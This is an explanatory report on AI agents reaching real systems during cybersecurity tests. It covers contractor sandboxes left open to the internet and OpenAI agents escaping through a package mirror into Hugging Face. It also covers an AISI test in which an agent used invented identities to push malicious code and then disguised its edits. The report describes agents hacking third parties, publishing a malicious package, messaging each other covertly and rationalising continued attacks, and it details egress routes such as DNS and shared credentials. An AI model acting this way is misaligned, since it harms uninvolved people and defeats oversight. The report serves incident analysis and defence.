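# Configuration Error and Contractor Risk in the Containment of AI Agents

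## What holds an AI agent in during a test, and who runs it

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Before developers release a new model, they test what it can do as an agent, including how well it can break into computer systems. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from reaching real systems. Containment is a broader term for all the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent's actions within an approved set of systems. An outside company often builds the sandbox and helps run the test.

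In 2026 several such sandboxes turned out to be connected to the internet. In one of them Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave Claude a hacking exercise against a made-up company. The prompt stated that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the sandbox, which belonged to the Israeli contractor Irregular, did have access. In four runs Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found a real company whose web address matched the fictional name, and broke in. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incident to a misunderstanding between the two firms and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. A misconfiguration is a wrong or missing setting that makes a system behave in a way its operators did not intend,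 even though the software itself has no flaw.

Text in an AI agent's prompt cannot close a network connection. Anyone assessing a test environment needs to know what was supposed to close the connection and who was responsible for checking that it was closed.

### Capture-the-flag tests and reduced safeguards

The exercise was a capture-the-flag test, a format that AI developers adopted from human security competitions. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a target machine, gives the agent a fictional scenario and asks it to break in and retrieve the flag. The agent chooses the method. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* describes the usual target as a server running specific vulnerable code. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines.

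These tests have grown quickly. Anthropic began in February 2025 with 40 challenges. ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI was running in July 2026, has 898 tasks, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026). In each task, the agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack. Siddik also points out that readers can learn nothing about a model's containment from its benchmark score.

The format of hacking tests makes agents hard to contain. Testers deliberately make their targets look real, so a real company's website does not look out of place to an agent that comes across it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month after its first disclosure, notes that hacking tests also reward persistence and inventiveness in getting round obstacles. Evaluators run these tests many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will turn up in some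 runs.

Testers usually run the model without the filters and monitoring that ship with its public version. The main filters are classifiers, separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited work such as writing malware. A hacking test with the classifiers on would largely measure the classifiers, but developers want to know what the model itself can do, partly to decide how strong the public safeguards have to be.

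The Claude models in the Irregular tests still had some restraint from their ordinary safety training. But OpenAI says in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that such training may be unfinished in a model under development. A tester who relies on it is also assuming the good behaviour that testing is supposed to establish. After an incident of its own, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in its *Incident Report* (2026) that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

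When an AI agent is tested without safeguards, the test environment is the main barrier. Anthropic wrote that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and added that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. A hacking test may have very few of the other defences that protect a commercial product when a network setting is wrong.

### The layers of containment

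AISI publishes Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, and a set of sandboxing tools. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the agent may use, whether it can break out onto the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. A real test environment has more than three parts, and a single wrong setting in any of them can matter.

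The main safeguard is isolating the agent's programs from the machine they run on. A container limits the files and processes a program can touch but shares the host's operating-system kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. OpenAI now puts containers inside lightweight virtual machines, so that escaping a container does not by itself give an agent control of the physical server. The technology news site The Stack reported that this makes escape substantially harder, though not impossible. One wrong word in the settings can remove the isolation. A tester using Inspect names the type of sandbox for each test, and AISI's manual page, *Sandboxing*, lists "local" among the types. This option means no sandbox, so the agent's commands run on the tester's machine with the tester's permissions.

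Network rules determine which machines may exchange traffic, so they control egress, the traffic leaving an environment and the routes by which it can leave. If an Inspect user supplies no configuration file for the standard Docker sandbox, Inspect generates one that switches networking off. A file supplied by the user replaces the generated one entirely, including that setting, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. A user who writes a file to add a second machine, as capture-the-flag tests often require, and forgets to switch networking off will therefore unintentionally give the sandbox outbound internet access.

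Default internet access also differs between suppliers. On the evaluation platform of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tests have no internet access by default under one type of hosting. For other types, METR tells users to verify isolation before relying on it. E2B, a commercial supplier, gives every sandbox outbound internet access unless the customer turns it off. A test that relies on the default setting may therefore be safe on one platform but not after a move to another.

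Name lookup, or DNS, turns a name such as a company's web address into a machine's numerical address. If a test range answers lookups only from its own list, an agent looking for a fictional company will reach the fictional machine or nothing. If the range passes lookups to the public system, the agent can reach a real company with the same name. Lookups can also carry data, so an environment that blocks web traffic but forwards lookups still lets data out. An OpenAI research agent used this route to communicate with an outside chatbot during training, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*.

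Agents often need to install software, and a package mirror lets them do so from an internal copy of the public registries. Allowing access to the public registries themselves is easier, but riskier. Docker's example of a strict rule blocks everything except package registries, but the ones it lists are public sites. Public registries also accept uploads, so a rule meant for downloads may also let an agent publish.

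Credentials are the passwords and keys that a service uses to identify who is making a request. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI wrote that it had given agents in many separate runs the same credential for its package mirror. Without exploiting any flaw, the agents used it to leave messages for one another, which connected runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Anthropic asks its partners to keep the keys to the model itself outside the environment.

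The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and environment and records what it does. In Inspect, the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. This protects the harness from the agent, but it also means the container's network block does not apply to the harness, which is easy to miss. If a tester gives the agent a web-search tool, the search runs outside the container, so the agent can search the web even though the container's network is blocked.

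The prompt should contain or reflect the scope statement, which lists the targets, actions and networks that a test permits and forbids. The prompt influences the agent but does not enforce these limits. An error in it can still do damage, because an agent that has read that there is no internet has a reason to treat everything it finds as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) points out that being able to reach a system does not mean the agent has permission to attack it, and that a written limit does not restrict a program until someone implements it as routes and permissions.

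Monitoring, the last layer, tracks the agent's actions and network traffic and should stop a run that goes wrong. If the shutdown doesn't work, monitoring only records the failure. In the name-lookup case, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

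Oversight makes it hard to disconnect an agent's environment from the network completely. According to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI says the infrastructure still needs some outside connections to collect performance figures, keep logs and manage logins. When OpenAI gave an agent full control of a host machine in a test copy of its environment, the agent reached the outside through a connection that the firewall allowed for a metrics service.

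Layers of containment help only if they fail independently. Anthropic conceded in August that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states the aim that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service should be enough to open access to the internet. Even a well-built sandbox may need monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

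### Who builds and runs the tests

The developer trains the model, decides who may test it before release and agrees to lift the safeguards. An external evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that builds or runs tests of the model. Some are companies, such as Irregular and Apollo Research; METR is a non-profit and AISI is part of a government. Suppliers provide the cloud computing and software, and an evaluator inherits their defaults, sometimes without knowing it. JFrog, for instance, makes the package mirror that OpenAI was using.

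Anthropic says it brings in outsiders because they offer a wider variety of environments and scenarios than it could build alone, and because their assessment is independent of the developer. Capacity is another reason. Irregular says it spends much of its time designing and building evaluations for governments and AI organisations, and few others can do the same work. Sandeep Bhimireddy, who runs the start-up Von AI, named only METR and Apollo Research alongside Irregular in remarks to CNBC (relayed by 凤凰网 in *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？*, 2026).

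When so few evaluators serve all the large developers, one faulty environment can affect several of them. Google, Meta and OpenAI models also reached real systems from tests run with Irregular. Shared software similarly spreads default settings between organizations, and METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have all adopted sandboxing tools from AISI.

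The remaining party consists of the companies, software maintainers and members of the public whose systems an agent may reach. They never agreed to take part, they cannot inspect the sandbox, and they may not notice an intrusion. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by the time of its July disclosure had not detected anything.

### Open paths, escapes and out-of-scope actions

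News coverage has tended to group these events as "rogue AI", a label Raftari considers of little use to engineers. The cases differ in whether the agent faced a barrier and whether the operators meant it to have the access it used.

In an *open-path failure*, an agent reaches outside systems by a route that people left open by mistake. The Irregular cases are open-path failures. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the firm's chief executive, Dan Lahav, acknowledged in November that the tests ran without configured isolation controls.

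In an *escape*, the agent gets out by defeating a barrier that was in place. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package mirror, got past the controls on outbound traffic, and then compromised parts of the production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In an *out-of-scope action*, an agent uses access it was deliberately given to do something the test did not authorise. This can happen without a mistake in the network settings or a broken barrier. In a July test, AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI (2026),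 whose models were involved in both the AISI and the Irregular tests, noted that the prompt in the AISI test named the permitted networks and some forbidden systems but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

One incident can contain more than one kind of failure. Weeks before the July escape, OpenAI's agents were already acting out of scope by misusing a credential the company had given them. AISI's network was set exactly as it wanted, but misconfiguration still played a part, because mistakes in some of its task prompts had led agents to conclude wrongly that the task had no solution within its limits. The name-lookup case is harder to classify. If OpenAI's engineers had counted the lookup service as part of the barrier, the agent defeated that barrier, but if they had not thought about the service, the path was already open.

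## Tests in which a contractor's setup was left open to the internet

Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI carried out break-ins during Irregular's tests, and Anthropic has disclosed the most about them. It has published two detailed accounts and the transcript of one run. OpenAI described its case in a few paragraphs, and Google and Meta gave statements to journalists. Most of what outsiders know about what happened in these tests therefore comes from Anthropic, and the other three cases may differ from Anthropic's in ways that nobody has reported.

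### Anthropic's four incidents

In all four cases, Anthropic intended Claude to attack a fictional target inside Irregular's environment, with no internet access. Anthropic had kept the test infrastructure away from its own sensitive systems and customer data, but had not checked as carefully that the environment was cut off from everyone else's systems.

The actual setup included a live internet connection. In one case, according to Anthropic, the container in which Claude worked could reach the internet directly. The company's general description of the fault is broader and refers to "the machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation", which could include practice targets as well as Claude's container. If so, checking only Claude's container would have missed part of the problem, because an agent that takes over a connected target can use the target's connection.

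All four prompts stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic acknowledged in a later alignment assessment that none of them listed the systems in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human turns. To break in, Claude mostly used weak passwords, exposed credentials and services that required no login, and it found no complex vulnerabilities.

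Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. They made up the incident with the matching company name, whose impact Anthropic considered the most serious of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The model reached the real company's production database and extracted credentials for its applications and infrastructure. According to the later assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July, Anthropic had not mentioned any deletion, so the first public description understated what had happened to the company.

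Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It assumed the company was in scope because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network, both of which resulted from the faulty setup. Anthropic did not explain in July what ended the runs.

The incident with Claude Mythos 5 occurred in a single run and harmed people with no connection to the scenario. Inside the simulated environment, Claude found what looked like a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers. One step was to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but no package with that name existed. Claude built a malicious package, made extensive efforts to register the accounts it needed, and published the package under the missing name, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it.

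Claude published the package to the real PyPI registry, where it stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained credentials from the company and used them to get into one of its databases. PyPI's automated security then removed the package, but Claude did not change course. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar on the systems showed 2026, and never reconsidered. When automated scanners started to install the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

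The third incident, also a single run, involved an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capability. It could not reach its fictional target and looked for alternatives. It tested at length whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was working on a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application through well-known weaknesses. Later it noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account with no link to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

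An assessor shouldn't rely on that stop, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from intermediate points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The model had also already broken into a company that had never agreed to take part by the time the original run ended.

Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved before training was complete. According to Anthropic's summary, the model broke into third parties' systems in a single run after being unable to abort its task. The wording suggests that the model tried to give up and that the harness had no working way to do so, which would be a separate setup fault. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the other three, but its preliminary view is that it was no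 more severe.

The fourth incident's January date matters more than its severity. In July, Anthropic had dated its earliest incidents to April, but at least one of Irregular's tests had an open connection three months before that. By Anthropic's account, neither company knew of the fault until late July, so for about six months two specialist firms unknowingly ran tests in which agents could reach the internet, and in some cases did.

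### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Google's cases became public last. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google confirmed on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the incidents, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. As in the earlier cases, the test was a capture-the-flag exercise in Irregular's environment, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other systems.

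Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had believed the three websites were part of the authorised test, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google also said the companies had suffered no damage. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the systems it entered (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Adkins said the model had stopped in all three cases, but she did not identify the organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords*, 2026).

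If this account is right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 did in a similar position, but the evidence is thin. It comes from the developer, and the affected companies remain anonymous, so they cannot confirm or dispute it. Sabin gives neither the version of Gemini nor the wording of the prompt. Google also told reporters that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not want. Anthropic leaned towards a similar view of its own incidents in July but revised it after closer study.

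The public knows least about Meta's case. In early August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during testing, and that the model had then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as in the cases other companies had reported. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) carries that statement and attributes the model's name, Muse Spark 1.1, to sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, but ComplexDiscovery treats the name as confirmed by Meta.

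The Information also reported that the model had altered the other company's internal environment. That would make the case considerably more serious, but ComplexDiscovery cautioned in August that Meta had not confirmed it. According to IBM, Irregular said the incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Both accounts can be true, because a model can do a lot of damage with a simple attack on a weak system.

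Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. News coverage since then has not mentioned one. Until Meta publishes it, nobody outside can say how many runs were involved, what the prompt said or how the run ended.

OpenAI's case with Irregular is separate from both its July escape and the AISI test. Irregular told OpenAI about it on 29 July. In outline, it closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI's models were told to find hidden information in a simulated environment and that they had no internet access, but the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model then exploited what OpenAI calls a basic security vulnerability in the real website. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. When OpenAI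 published its post, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no impact beyond the site's own data.

OpenAI did not name the model or say how many runs there were. Press reports have filled some of these gaps incorrectly. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* includes GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that Irregular was testing, but OpenAI's post names that model only in connection with AISI. CyberScoop also says Mythos confused the real and fictional domains, but Anthropic says it was Opus 4.7.

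Adding up the victims in these disclosures would probably give too high a total, because Irregular says that models from several of its customers targeted the same real domain. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked may well be the one that OpenAI's model attacked, and it could also be one of Google's three. If so, competing developers' models repeatedly broke into a single badly protected company because a contractor had happened to pick its name.

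### Irregular's account

Irregular published its post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had made public disclosures and before Google did. It focuses on the test with the name collision. The test was meant to show whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

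The instructions gave the model the target's name and its internal addresses in the simulation. Irregular says the model stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. In "a handful" of cases, models targeted the real domain instead, usually late in a run and often after hundreds of turns. In one case, a model moved on to a different site with a somewhat similar name and obtained publicly posted credentials.

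Irregular says that internet access was left on unintentionally, and it blames "human oversight" for the use of a fictional name that belonged to a real site. Its engineers typically check that such names do not belong to a real company or website, but this domain was not widely known and their initial review missed it. Irregular adds that the site lacked several common security practices, so most frontier models could easily exploit it. That is a reasonable argument against reading the incidents as a sign of unusual capability, but it does not excuse the setup, since many small organisations have weak security.

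According to the post, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more across several models before a release, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's longest run took about 34 hours of active work, nearly half of 72 hours. This schedule leaves little time to check an environment before the tests start or to review what the agents did before the results are due.

Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The figure is hard to use because Irregular does not define an advanced simulation or say how many of them had an open internet connection. Judging the danger of an open connection requires knowing how often agents used one when it was available, and runs in a properly sealed environment provide no evidence of that.

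A more serious problem is that Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says that each of the three incidents it disclosed in July involved a different fictional scenario. On the most charitable reading, Irregular meant only the name collision, which would explain the Opus 4.7 runs and the cases at OpenAI and perhaps Meta and Google. But then its post explains almost nothing about the Mythos 5 and internal-model incidents. Those tests also had open connections, so the underlying fault must have extended beyond one scenario. Irregular says its immediate response included disabling "the affected evaluation", in the singular, and reviewing all relevant logs.

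Outside experts criticised the post on similar grounds. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also found three different explanations of the name collision in the post: a failed check, a domain too obscure to find, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. These need different remedies, and Irregular's proposal to recheck names continually would directly address only the third. The post does not establish that the real domain was registered after the test was built.

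Woodward's broadest complaint was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post gives no total number of incidents, no dates for the fixes, no named person responsible for them and no test that an outsider could use to confirm that they work. The complaint seems right, and this is the most important weakness for a customer deciding whether to use Irregular's environments again. One criticism in The Record's article, that Irregular did not state whether it had notified the affected third parties, is wrong, because the post says that Irregular made sure they were notified.

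Irregular also wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had made no public comment by then, and readers of the post-mortem could not have known that a fourth developer was involved. An Irregular spokesperson later told Sabin that the Gemini incidents involved the same security issues as the others and that the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

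It is also unclear to what extent the open connection was a mistake. Irregular says that access was unintentional, but the post-mortem also defends controlled internet access as "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because real attackers use the internet. A source familiar with the matter told Sabin that the tests were "typically internet-enabled" and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures. Someone may have misconfigured the environment, or it may have worked as Irregular's engineers expected but not as the developers assumed.

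Irregular promised an open white paper on internet access and on best practice more generally. OpenAI said in August that it looked forward to taking part. The Record noted that Irregular had given no publication date. News coverage since late September gives no indication that the paper has been published, though it could have been released without being reported. The fullest public account of how Irregular's environments failed is still the one by Anthropic, its customer.

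### The faults that recur

Four setup faults recur in these accounts. The table shows where the developers, Irregular or the press have reported each one. "Unclear" means that the accounts do not establish whether the fault was present.

| Model | Open internet route | Problem with a name | Intended target hard to reach | Prompt denied internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Company name matched a real domain | Yes | Yes |
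| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Instructions named a package that did not exist on a real registry | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic's internal model | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Gemini | Yes | Company name matched a real one | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta's model | Yes | Implied by Irregular | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's model | Yes | Company name matched a real domain | Unclear | Yes |

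The open route is the only one of the four factors that appears in every row, and the only one the incidents required. In a sealed environment, an agent that searches for a fictional company can't find a real one with the same name, and an agent that can't reach its target fails the test. Anthropic says it believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The route stayed open because the developers and Irregular relied on a description of the network that nobody had checked by trying to reach the internet from inside.

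Irregular described a collision between the fictional company's name and a real one. Searching for real companies with the same name might have protected the victim of the Opus 4.7 runs, but not the security company in the Mythos 5 incident, whose name appeared nowhere in the scenario. The weakness there was an unregistered package name in a document that pointed to a real public registry. A check would have to cover every name in the environment that an agent might look up or claim outside it, including packages, email domains and web addresses. It would also have to be repeated, as Irregular says, because people register new names all the time.

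The unreachable targets have received the least attention. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has publicly explained why Opus 4.7 and the internal model had trouble reaching their simulated targets. The machines may have been down, the internal network may have been faulty, or the agents may have made mistakes. Irregular said that most runs stayed inside the simulation, which suggests that the target in the name-collision test usually worked.

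An agent that cannot make progress on the intended path, whatever the cause, has more reason to try others, as in the AISI test with the faulty task prompts. A broken target therefore creates a containment problem as well as spoiling the results. Anthropic has since added a capture-the-flag task with no in-scope solution to its pre-release testing. It concedes that it had never before tested a cybersecurity exercise that combined that condition with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The Opus 4.6 case may be another example, if the model really did try to abandon a task and could not.

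The false statement in the prompt was presumably meant to describe the environment accurately and save the agent wasted effort, but it misled the agent once the route to the internet was open. The prompts in Anthropic's tests made this worse because they stated no restrictions, so even an agent that had worked out the truth had no written rule that the real company was off limits.

A clearer prompt would probably have prevented some of the damage. Anthropic thinks Claude would likely not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained clearly which systems were in scope. Its re-runs partly support this view. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcript that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous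 evidence that it was on the real internet.

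## Deciding whether the setup or the agent failed, and counting the cases

An open connection explains how Mythos 5 reached real systems, but not why it continued despite better evidence that they were real. Such cases often have one cause in the setup and another in the agent, so whoever records them needs a method for separating the two.

### Five questions to ask about a case

The questions below sort the cases that developers and evaluators have made public. An assessor should ask them about each route the agent used, because one incident can involve several routes.

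1. Was a barrier in place on this route? The evidence is the configuration as it stood during the run. A design document records only what somebody meant to build.
2. Did the agent defeat the barrier? Logs may show that it exploited a flaw, forged a credential or got round a rule that had already refused it. If so, the case is an escape.
3. Did the operators intend the agent to have this access? If they did, and the agent used it for something the test did not authorise, the case is an out-of-scope action. If they did not, and no barrier stood in the way, it is an open-path failure.
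4. Would a correct setting have prevented the harm?
5. Would a better-behaved agent have stopped?

Question 3 has no clear answer when the developer and the contractor intended different things, as may have happened at Irregular. If Irregular's engineers meant the connection to be on, they would count the break-ins as out-of-scope actions. The developer's intention is the better basis for an answer, because the developer told the agent in its prompt that there was no internet. A scope statement that both firms signed before the run would remove the ambiguity.

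In question 4, a "correct" setting should mean the one the operators intended at the time. If it meant any setting that would have stopped the agent, nearly every escape would count as a misconfiguration, because an engineer can nearly always find such a setting in hindsight.

Question 5 needs a standard of comparison. A competent human tester who came across a real company's customer records would stop and call the client, and it seems fair to hold an agent to the same standard. If the same model or a different one stopped in the same position in other runs, that is evidence that an agent can meet this standard.

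The answers to questions 4 and 5 can both be yes. The Opus 4.7 incident was an open-path failure that the intended network setting would have prevented, and the agent also knew that it was attacking a real company. In the January incident with an early Opus 4.6, Irregular's network and Anthropic's harness were both misconfigured, so a record that blamed only the contractor would be wrong. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it. The harness misconfiguration stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also broke into a third party's machine.

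### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's July incident is the clearest escape on record. OpenAI meant to cut the sandboxes off from the internet, but they used a package mirror that could connect to the internet to download software.

Agents had been misusing the mirror for two months. In May, during training runs, they began leaving one another messages on it, and by 26 May some had exploited a flaw in it to get online. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity put the mirror out of service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the mirror offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents used the same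 service to get back on the internet.

Over the next few days, the agents searched for answers to the test by combining login credentials exposed online with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

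OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get online on 9 July, so a barrier was in place. The agent then got round these controls. The case is an escape because OpenAI had intended to allow access to the mirror but not to the internet.

Question 4 is harder. No single setting differed from what OpenAI's engineers intended, but several of their choices made the escape easier or slower to detect. Runs that should have been separate shared a mirror and a credential. OpenAI used software to monitor models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The tasks were also a problem. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any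 OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

A better-behaved agent would have stopped, and some did. One noted that others were attacking Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." But good behaviour also depended on the setup. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during this benchmark could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt. An agent that behaves badly in a bare test harness may behave much better in a product, so it is risky to treat its behaviour as a fixed property of the model.

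The five questions do not cover OpenAI's decisions to keep testing, which were the most avoidable part of this incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. An incident record therefore needs a separate entry for what the operators knew and when.

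### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in its July test, which used seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

Most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly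 avoided through human vigilance.

AISI chose not to put a barrier on the internet route, so this was an out-of-scope action. The faults in the task prompts were unintended, and correcting them would probably have prevented some of the behaviour, but AISI reports that in some runs agents acted this way even with the instructions they needed. A better-behaved agent would not have deceived a volunteer, and in 112 of the 122 runs the agents took no such action.

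Some writers would still count this as a setup failure. Hexnode, a software company, lists AISI's "permissive" testing conditions as a contributing factor, alongside the misconfiguration at Irregular. AISI partly agrees. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. But checking the configuration against the specification would not have caught this misjudgement of risk, because an assessor would have had to question the specification itself.

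### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had used an open path and, because it had been told in its prompt that there was no internet, had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. The newest of the three models had also stopped when it realised its target was real. By 31 August the company was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment calls the alignment problems biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude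 said they were.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the output of each command in the incident, without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said the system was real in only three places, about 1% of its actions.

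This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, while the original model had failed to raise the subject on its own. They also saw the outputs without the preceding context, which included the false statement that there was no internet. Part of the gap may therefore come from Anthropic's prompt.

A second experiment is harder to dismiss. Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A false belief about the environment cannot be the whole explanation if the model's actions stay the same when its statements about the environment change. Only a line stating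 outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. In Anthropic's re-runs, it engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time, and almost as often (67%) when a domain record showed a long-established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of that remaining engagement was harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. For this model, a written scope statement would probably have helped more than a more accurate description of the network.

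Anthropic also tested how long such a statement stays effective. When it reminded Mythos 5 of the permitted scope immediately before the next action, the model stopped in 90% of re-runs. When the model worked for three turns between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 40%. The Mythos 5 run in the incident had nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic did not test a rule placed at the start of a run that long, but these results give little reason to expect the model to follow it throughout.

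To find out whether other models would behave similarly, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

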